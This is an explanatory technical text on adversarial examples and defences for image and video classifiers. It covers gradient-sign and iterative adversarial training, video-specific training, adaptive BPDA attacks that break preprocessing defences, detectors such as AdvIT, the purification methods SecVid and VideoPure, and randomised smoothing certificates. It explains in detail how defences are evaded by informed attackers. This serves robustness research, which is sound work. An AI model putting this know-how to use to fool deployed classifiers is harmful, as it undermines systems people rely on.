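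The gradient-sign method made the examples cheap enough to compute afresh at every training step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after a gradient-sign step:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

The equal weights were their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not look for better ones.

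For logistic regression, the effect of this training can be written out exactly. The gradient-sign step lowers every image's margin, y(w·x + b), by ε Σ|w_i|, so the adversarial half of the loss is

log(1 + exp( ε Σ|w_i| − y(w·x + b) ))

(The paper's own formula also multiplies ε Σ|w_i| by y. This is presumably a slip, since it would reward large weights whenever y = −1.)

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds λ Σ|w_i| to the ordinary loss, where λ is a constant. The difference is that adversarial training puts the penalty inside the logarithm. Suppose the weights' sizes add up to 10, and both ε and λ are 0.25:

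| Margin on the clean image | Ordinary loss | Loss on the adversarial image | Ordinary loss plus L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 2.50 |

When the margin is large, the adversarial penalty almost disappears, while the L1 penalty stays at 2.5. With several classes, L1 weight decay is even harsher, because it penalises the weights as if one perturbation could do the most possible damage to every class score at once. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients did not improve test accuracy.

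Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000. The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training when the error on adversarial validation digits stopped improving. Four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error of 1.14%, so the gain at the same network size was about 0.36 percentage points. The 0.782% average was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method.

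The network's error on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Adversarial examples also transferred less well. Those made on the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, and those made on the new network fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

Training on random noise did not work as a substitute for training on adversarial examples. Networks trained with noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of gradient-sign examples, depending on the kind of noise. The linear explanation predicts this, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

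Perturbing hidden layers, which had been essential in 2013, usually worked worse than perturbing the input. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs have a fixed range. Networks with unbounded units could make their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

### Why one step was not enough

The 17.9% error rate measures resistance to the same one-step attack that the team used in training. A network can lower its loss at the end of that step without lowering it elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the clean image, rises to 3 halfway along the step and falls back to 0.1 at the end. Training on the end point would leave the peak in place, and an attacker who takes small steps would reach it.

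Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that training cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They tried attacks without this problem, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but these improved test accuracy less.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples could label nearly all such examples correctly and almost none made by an iterative attack. They instead trained on the worst perturbation that several gradient-sign steps could find:

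minimise over the weights: the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with max |δ_i| ≤ ε

Adversarial training runs the attack again for every batch of training images, so each step in the search for better network weights includes a search for adversarial examples. This method produced the CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attacks on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that robustness on images is still unsolved in 2026. But these models are commercial products, so the results may understate what adversarial training can achieve.

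### Adversarial training on clips

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does each weight update, so training with a one-step attack takes about twice as long as ordinary training, and training with a ten-step attack about eleven times as long. A 32-frame clip holds 32 times as many numbers as one frame. If computing time grows in proportion, one weight update with a ten-step attack on clips takes as long as 352 ordinary updates on single images. UCF101 has 9,537 training videos in the usual split, so ten passes through them with a ten-step attack would require computing 953,700 extra gradients.

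Jiang and colleagues say that few people have studied adversarial training for video, partly because it takes so much computation. Wang and colleagues proposed a faster version in 2025. Lo and Patel's *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) used several sets of normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features. Kinfu and Vidal point out that the paper tested this defence only against weak attacks.

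Kinfu and Vidal's own study starts with how to make the training attack strong. They ran the iterative gradient-sign attack on a 3D ResNeXt-101 with many combinations of step size and number of steps. Only a narrow range of step sizes came close to the highest loss. For budgets from 1 to 12 brightness levels, the best step size α grew linearly with the budget:

α ≈ 0.2 (ε + 1)

The best step is therefore 1 level for a budget of 4 and 1.8 levels for a budget of 8. Smaller steps make the attack much weaker. Steps longer than 2ε all have the same effect, because the allowed range for each pixel value is 2ε wide and any such step takes the value to its limit. After ten passes of adversarial training, the same step size was still the best, but a wider range of step sizes worked. The formula comes from one network and one dataset, so other models may need a different one.

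The table shows that, contrary to expectation, the strongest training attack did not produce the most robust network. The test attack always used the best step size.

| Training budget and step size | Clean accuracy | Test budget 4 | Test budget 8 | Test budget 12 | Test budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| Budget 8, best step (1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
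| Budget 8, half the best step | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| Budget 8, step of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Budget 4, step of 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Budget 12, step of 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Kinfu and Vidal conclude that a network becomes more robust when the perturbation budget is smaller in training than at test time, but their results only partly support this. At a test budget of 8, training with a budget of 4 gave 19.9% accuracy, while training with a budget of 8 gave 23.3%. At a test budget of 12, training with a budget of 8 beat training with 12 by only 0.1 percentage points. They also write that matching the two budgets almost always works best, which fits their results better.

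Training with the best step size left clean accuracy at only 28.8%, so the network had not learned the basic task well. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse, and this may be an example. Even the better networks lost much of their clean accuracy. Training at a budget of 4 raised accuracy under the matching attack from 2.65% to 40.5%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points.

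### Varying the budget and cleaning the clip

Since no single budget worked best everywhere, Kinfu and Vidal proposed three defences that change the training attack or add to it.

Adaptive adversarial training draws each budget at random from the even numbers from 0 to 12, with probability proportional to the network's current loss at that budget. If there were only three budgets, with losses of 1, 2 and 5, the network would train on the third 62.5% of the time. The method updates the probabilities every ten passes through the data.

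Curriculum adversarial training gradually raises the perturbation budget from 0 to 12 during training. Generative adversarial training puts a second network, the generator, in front of the classifier to remove perturbations. The generator learns to reconstruct the original video, while a third network learns to distinguish the generator's output from real video. All three networks train together.

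| Defence | Clean accuracy | Test budget 4 | Test budget 8 | Test budget 12 | Test budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Curriculum, rising budget | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Curriculum, falling budget | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% |
| Generator with an ordinary classifier | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Generative adversarial training | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

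The rising curriculum beat every fixed budget under attack, but its accuracy on clean videos was three points lower than with a budget and step of 8. A falling budget gave worse results in every column, including on clean videos, although it ended with the easiest examples. Strong attacks early in training probably prevent the network from learning useful features. Even with a rising budget, the network still overfitted, as the gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing.

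The last two rows are not comparable with the others. The attack in these tests did not target the generator, so the attacker was effectively unaware of it.

Kinfu and Vidal also trained with several types of attack at once: the one-shot and frame-by-frame attacks, an adversarial patch and an adversarial border. On 100 videos, these attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy to between 0% and 7%. Adaptive training raised this to between 67.5% and 80.2%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.6%. The training helped much less against colour flicker, an attack it had not included, raising accuracy only from 42.3% to 53.1%.

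### Attackers who know the defence

Many video defences process the clip before it reaches the classifier and don't change the classifier itself. An attacker who knows about the defence attacks it and the classifier as one model. This is difficult if the defence has no useful gradient. The usual solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the clip through the defence as normal but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the clip unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over several runs.

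Shuffling a clip's frames can defend against an ordinary attack but fail against one adapted to the defence. Many action classifiers still recognise a clip with its frames out of order, while a perturbation computed for the original order may stop working. Jiang and colleagues tested shuffling on a non-local network with UCF101 and a perturbation budget of four levels. It lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 95% and raised accuracy under the ordinary iterative attack from 8.9% to 84.1%. When they ran the same attack with BPDA, accuracy fell to 12.9%. Averaging over random runs lowered it to 5.9%, below the undefended network's 8.9%.

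The 84.1% accuracy was measured only against attacks designed for a model without the defence. The defence would be useful if it could stay secret, but an attacker who learned about the shuffling could make perturbations that depend less on the order of the frames. Attackers may not even need to know about it, because temporal translation, which averages gradients over shifted copies of the clip, lowered accuracy to 12.9% without using any information about the defence.

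An attacker who knows the defence can still use an attack that ignores it, or leave the video unchanged. So a defence's accuracy under the best informed attack can't be higher than its accuracy under any uninformed attack or on clean videos. If a test shows higher accuracy under the informed attack, that attack was too weak. In the test with several attack types, Kinfu and Vidal's generative defence was 79.3% accurate on clean videos but between 81.9% and 86.6% accurate under four of the attacks, so those attacks helped the classifier.

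### Detecting frames that do not fit

Neighbouring frames of a video usually show the same scene with small movements, so a defender can use one frame to predict another. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to detect adversarial frames. It estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one, adds a little random noise to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels along it. The result is a "pseudo frame" that should look like the current frame without containing its perturbation. If the model gives very different outputs for the two frames, the detector flags the current one as adversarial.

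For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues replace every frame of the clip with its pseudo frame. They collect the model's scores for all frames into one probability distribution P for the original clip and another, Q, for the pseudo frames, and compare them with

Σ_i (P_i − Q_i) · log(P_i / Q_i)

With two outcomes, this is 0.08 if the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and 3.52 if they change to 0.1 and 0.9.

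AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames across several tasks, in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also tested informed attackers, who tried to fool the model on the current frame and its pseudo frames at once. These attackers averaged across 30 samples of the random noise, but the detection rate stayed almost the same.

However, that attack, as formulated, changes only the current frame. A pseudo frame consists of pixels from an earlier frame, so the attacker can influence it only through the estimated flow. Someone who edits a whole video can put a smoothly changing pattern in every frame, and the pseudo frames will carry the pattern too.

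In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested AdvIT against the later attacks U3D, GEO-TRAP and StyleFool, the last of which gives a video a new visual style before perturbing it. AdvIT caught only 9% to 31% of the altered videos. Because it does not change the classifier's answers, its errors on clean videos are false alarms, which occurred at rates of 3.2% on UCF101 and 4.1% on HMDB51. It also increased the processing time per video from 6–11 milliseconds to more than 430 milliseconds.

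*PAT* (2021) describes a detector that classifies frames individually and flags a video if at least three look adversarial. Its AUC is 94.2%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial video scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Requiring three frames avoids some false alarms, but an attack that alters only one or two could go unflagged even if the detector recognised every altered frame.

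A detector alone leaves the system without a label, so *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) adds denoising. It rebuilds suspicious frames from clean neighbours and then removes remaining noise within each frame. Lo and Patel note that its tests covered only black-box attacks. Rebuilding frames also requires clean neighbours, and an attack on every frame would leave none.

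### Compressing and rebuilding the video

Song and colleagues' own defence, SecVid, rebuilds every video whether or not it looks suspicious. It borrows from compressive sensing, a way to reconstruct a signal from few measurements when most of its values are close to zero in a suitable representation. SecVid works in three stages:

1. A convolutional network turns each frame into a larger representation in which most values are near zero.
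2. A clustering algorithm replaces each part of that representation with the nearest of 1,024 stored values.
3. A second network reconstructs the frame from these stored values.

The second stage can erase small changes. If the nearest stored values are 0.2 and 0.6, then 0.31 and 0.35 both become 0.2. But a change from 0.39 to 0.41 moves the result from 0.2 to 0.6, so rounding can also amplify a perturbation. An attacker who knew the stored values could look for places where this happens.

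The SecVid defence learns from the classifier's training videos and needs no adversarial examples. Song and colleagues collected 3,911 adversarial videos that fooled the unprotected classifiers. With SecVid, the classifiers labelled 79% to 100% of them correctly, depending on the attack, dataset and classifier, compared with 54% to 71% with DiffPure, a diffusion defence that works frame by frame. SecVid reduced accuracy on unaltered UCF101 videos from 78.3% to 73.7% for C3D and from 87.6% to 85.2% for I3D. Processing a video took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long as without the defence.

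All of these attacks targeted classifiers without SecVid. Song and colleagues included one test meant to represent an informed attacker, in which a square patch of random noise covered 5% of every frame. With SecVid, the classifiers still labelled 72% to 89% of the videos correctly. The patch may be hard for SecVid's first stage to handle, but the attack as they describe it does not follow a gradient through the three stages. A proper test would use BPDA for the rounding and ordinary backpropagation for the two networks.

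Another result suggests that the attacks were too weak to measure SecVid's limits. Raising the budget from 8 to 64 levels, a quarter of the full range, left accuracy at 92.3% under U3D and 100% under GEO-TRAP. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack should fall when the budget grows eightfold, so these numbers probably reflect how poorly attacks on one system transfer to another.

### Purifying the video with a diffusion model

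A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. To purify an input, a defender adds noise to cover the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. Suppose the first step scales each input value to 90% and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. A perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to 0.027, about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the video.

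Jiang and colleagues' VideoPure uses ModelScope, a diffusion model for video, so it can use information from several frames at once. It runs the denoising process in reverse for six steps instead of adding random noise, and copies the noise predicted for the first frame to all the others. It then denoises the clip, at each step pushing the result away from the original input while using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. This gives seven cleaned versions of the clip. The classifier labels each version, and a majority vote decides the final label.

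VideoPure lowered accuracy on clean videos from 100% to between 91% and 98%, depending on the network and dataset. It took 8.5 seconds per video on one graphics card, while DiffPure took 37.8 seconds with the same diffusion model. The table gives accuracy for the non-local network on UCF101.

| Attack | Attacker knows the defence | Shuffling | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 94% | 96% |
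| Iterative | No | 84.1% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Temporal translation | No | 12.9% | 72.3% | 55.4% |
| Iterative with BPDA | Yes | 12.9% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | Yes | 9.9% | 62.4% | 80.2% |
| BPDA averaged over 20 runs | Yes | 5.9% | 39.6% | 97.0% |
| Diffattack, made for diffusion defences | Yes | – | 65.4% | 89.1% |

VideoPure averages 85.9% over the six attacks on this network, but an attacker can choose the one that works best, so the right summary is its lowest figure. That is 55.4%, under plain temporal translation. For the other three combinations of network and dataset, the lowest figures are between 61% and 66%.

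Two of the informed attacks left accuracy higher than it was on clean videos, so they cannot have found the worst perturbations. When Jiang and colleagues raised the budget to 16 levels, the uninformed iterative attack lowered accuracy to 73.3%, while the informed one still left it at 100%.

Tests of VideoPure's separate parts suggest the reason. With only the reversed denoising, accuracy was 94.1% under the uninformed attack and 39.6% under the informed one. Pushing the result away from the original raised accuracy under the informed attack to 99.0% but lowered it under the uninformed one to 85.1%. Removing more of the perturbation should help in both cases, so this step probably works by making the attacker's gradient misleading. Jiang and colleagues support this explanation when they say they want to trap the attack in a local optimum. Kinfu and Vidal cite earlier work on images by Athalye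 and colleagues, which showed that defences that obscure gradients give a false sense of security.

Stronger attacks on VideoPure are possible but slow. Jiang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 videos and found 73.3% accuracy for VideoPure, 26.7% for DiffPure and 3.3% for shuffling. The sample was small because one component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours on a single video. A slow defence can therefore look stronger than it is, because few people have the computing time to attack it thoroughly.

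### Guarantees for clips and streams

A certified defence avoids the dependence on particular attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The method that scales best is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If each value receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

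R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 gives 0 and 0.99 gives 2.33.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.16. Changing every entry of a 32-frame clip by four brightness levels gives an L2 norm of about 34, almost thirty times as much. The same change to a single frame gives about 6. With a fixed budget per pixel, this kind of guarantee therefore covers less of the allowed change as clips get longer, unless the model can tolerate stronger noise. Video may allow somewhat more noise, since neighbouring frames share much of their content.

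Noise also lowers accuracy. When Song and colleagues tried a smoothing defence on I3D with UCF101, clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 53.8%, and the classifier correctly labelled only 9% to 25% of the adversarial videos. They measured accuracy under attack and did not compute guarantees. Certification can require classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one input, which would take about 18 minutes per video at the 10.75 milliseconds I3D took for each video in their tests.

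Researchers have extended certification to video classifiers, and some of their guarantees cover bounded changes to optical flow instead of pixels. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) points out that ordinary certificates assume the model handles each input separately, so that a perturbation to one does not affect the prediction for another. In live video, a single altered frame can appear in 16 successive windows of C3D, and the attacker can choose each new perturbation based on earlier ones. A certificate that treats the windows as independent may therefore not hold.
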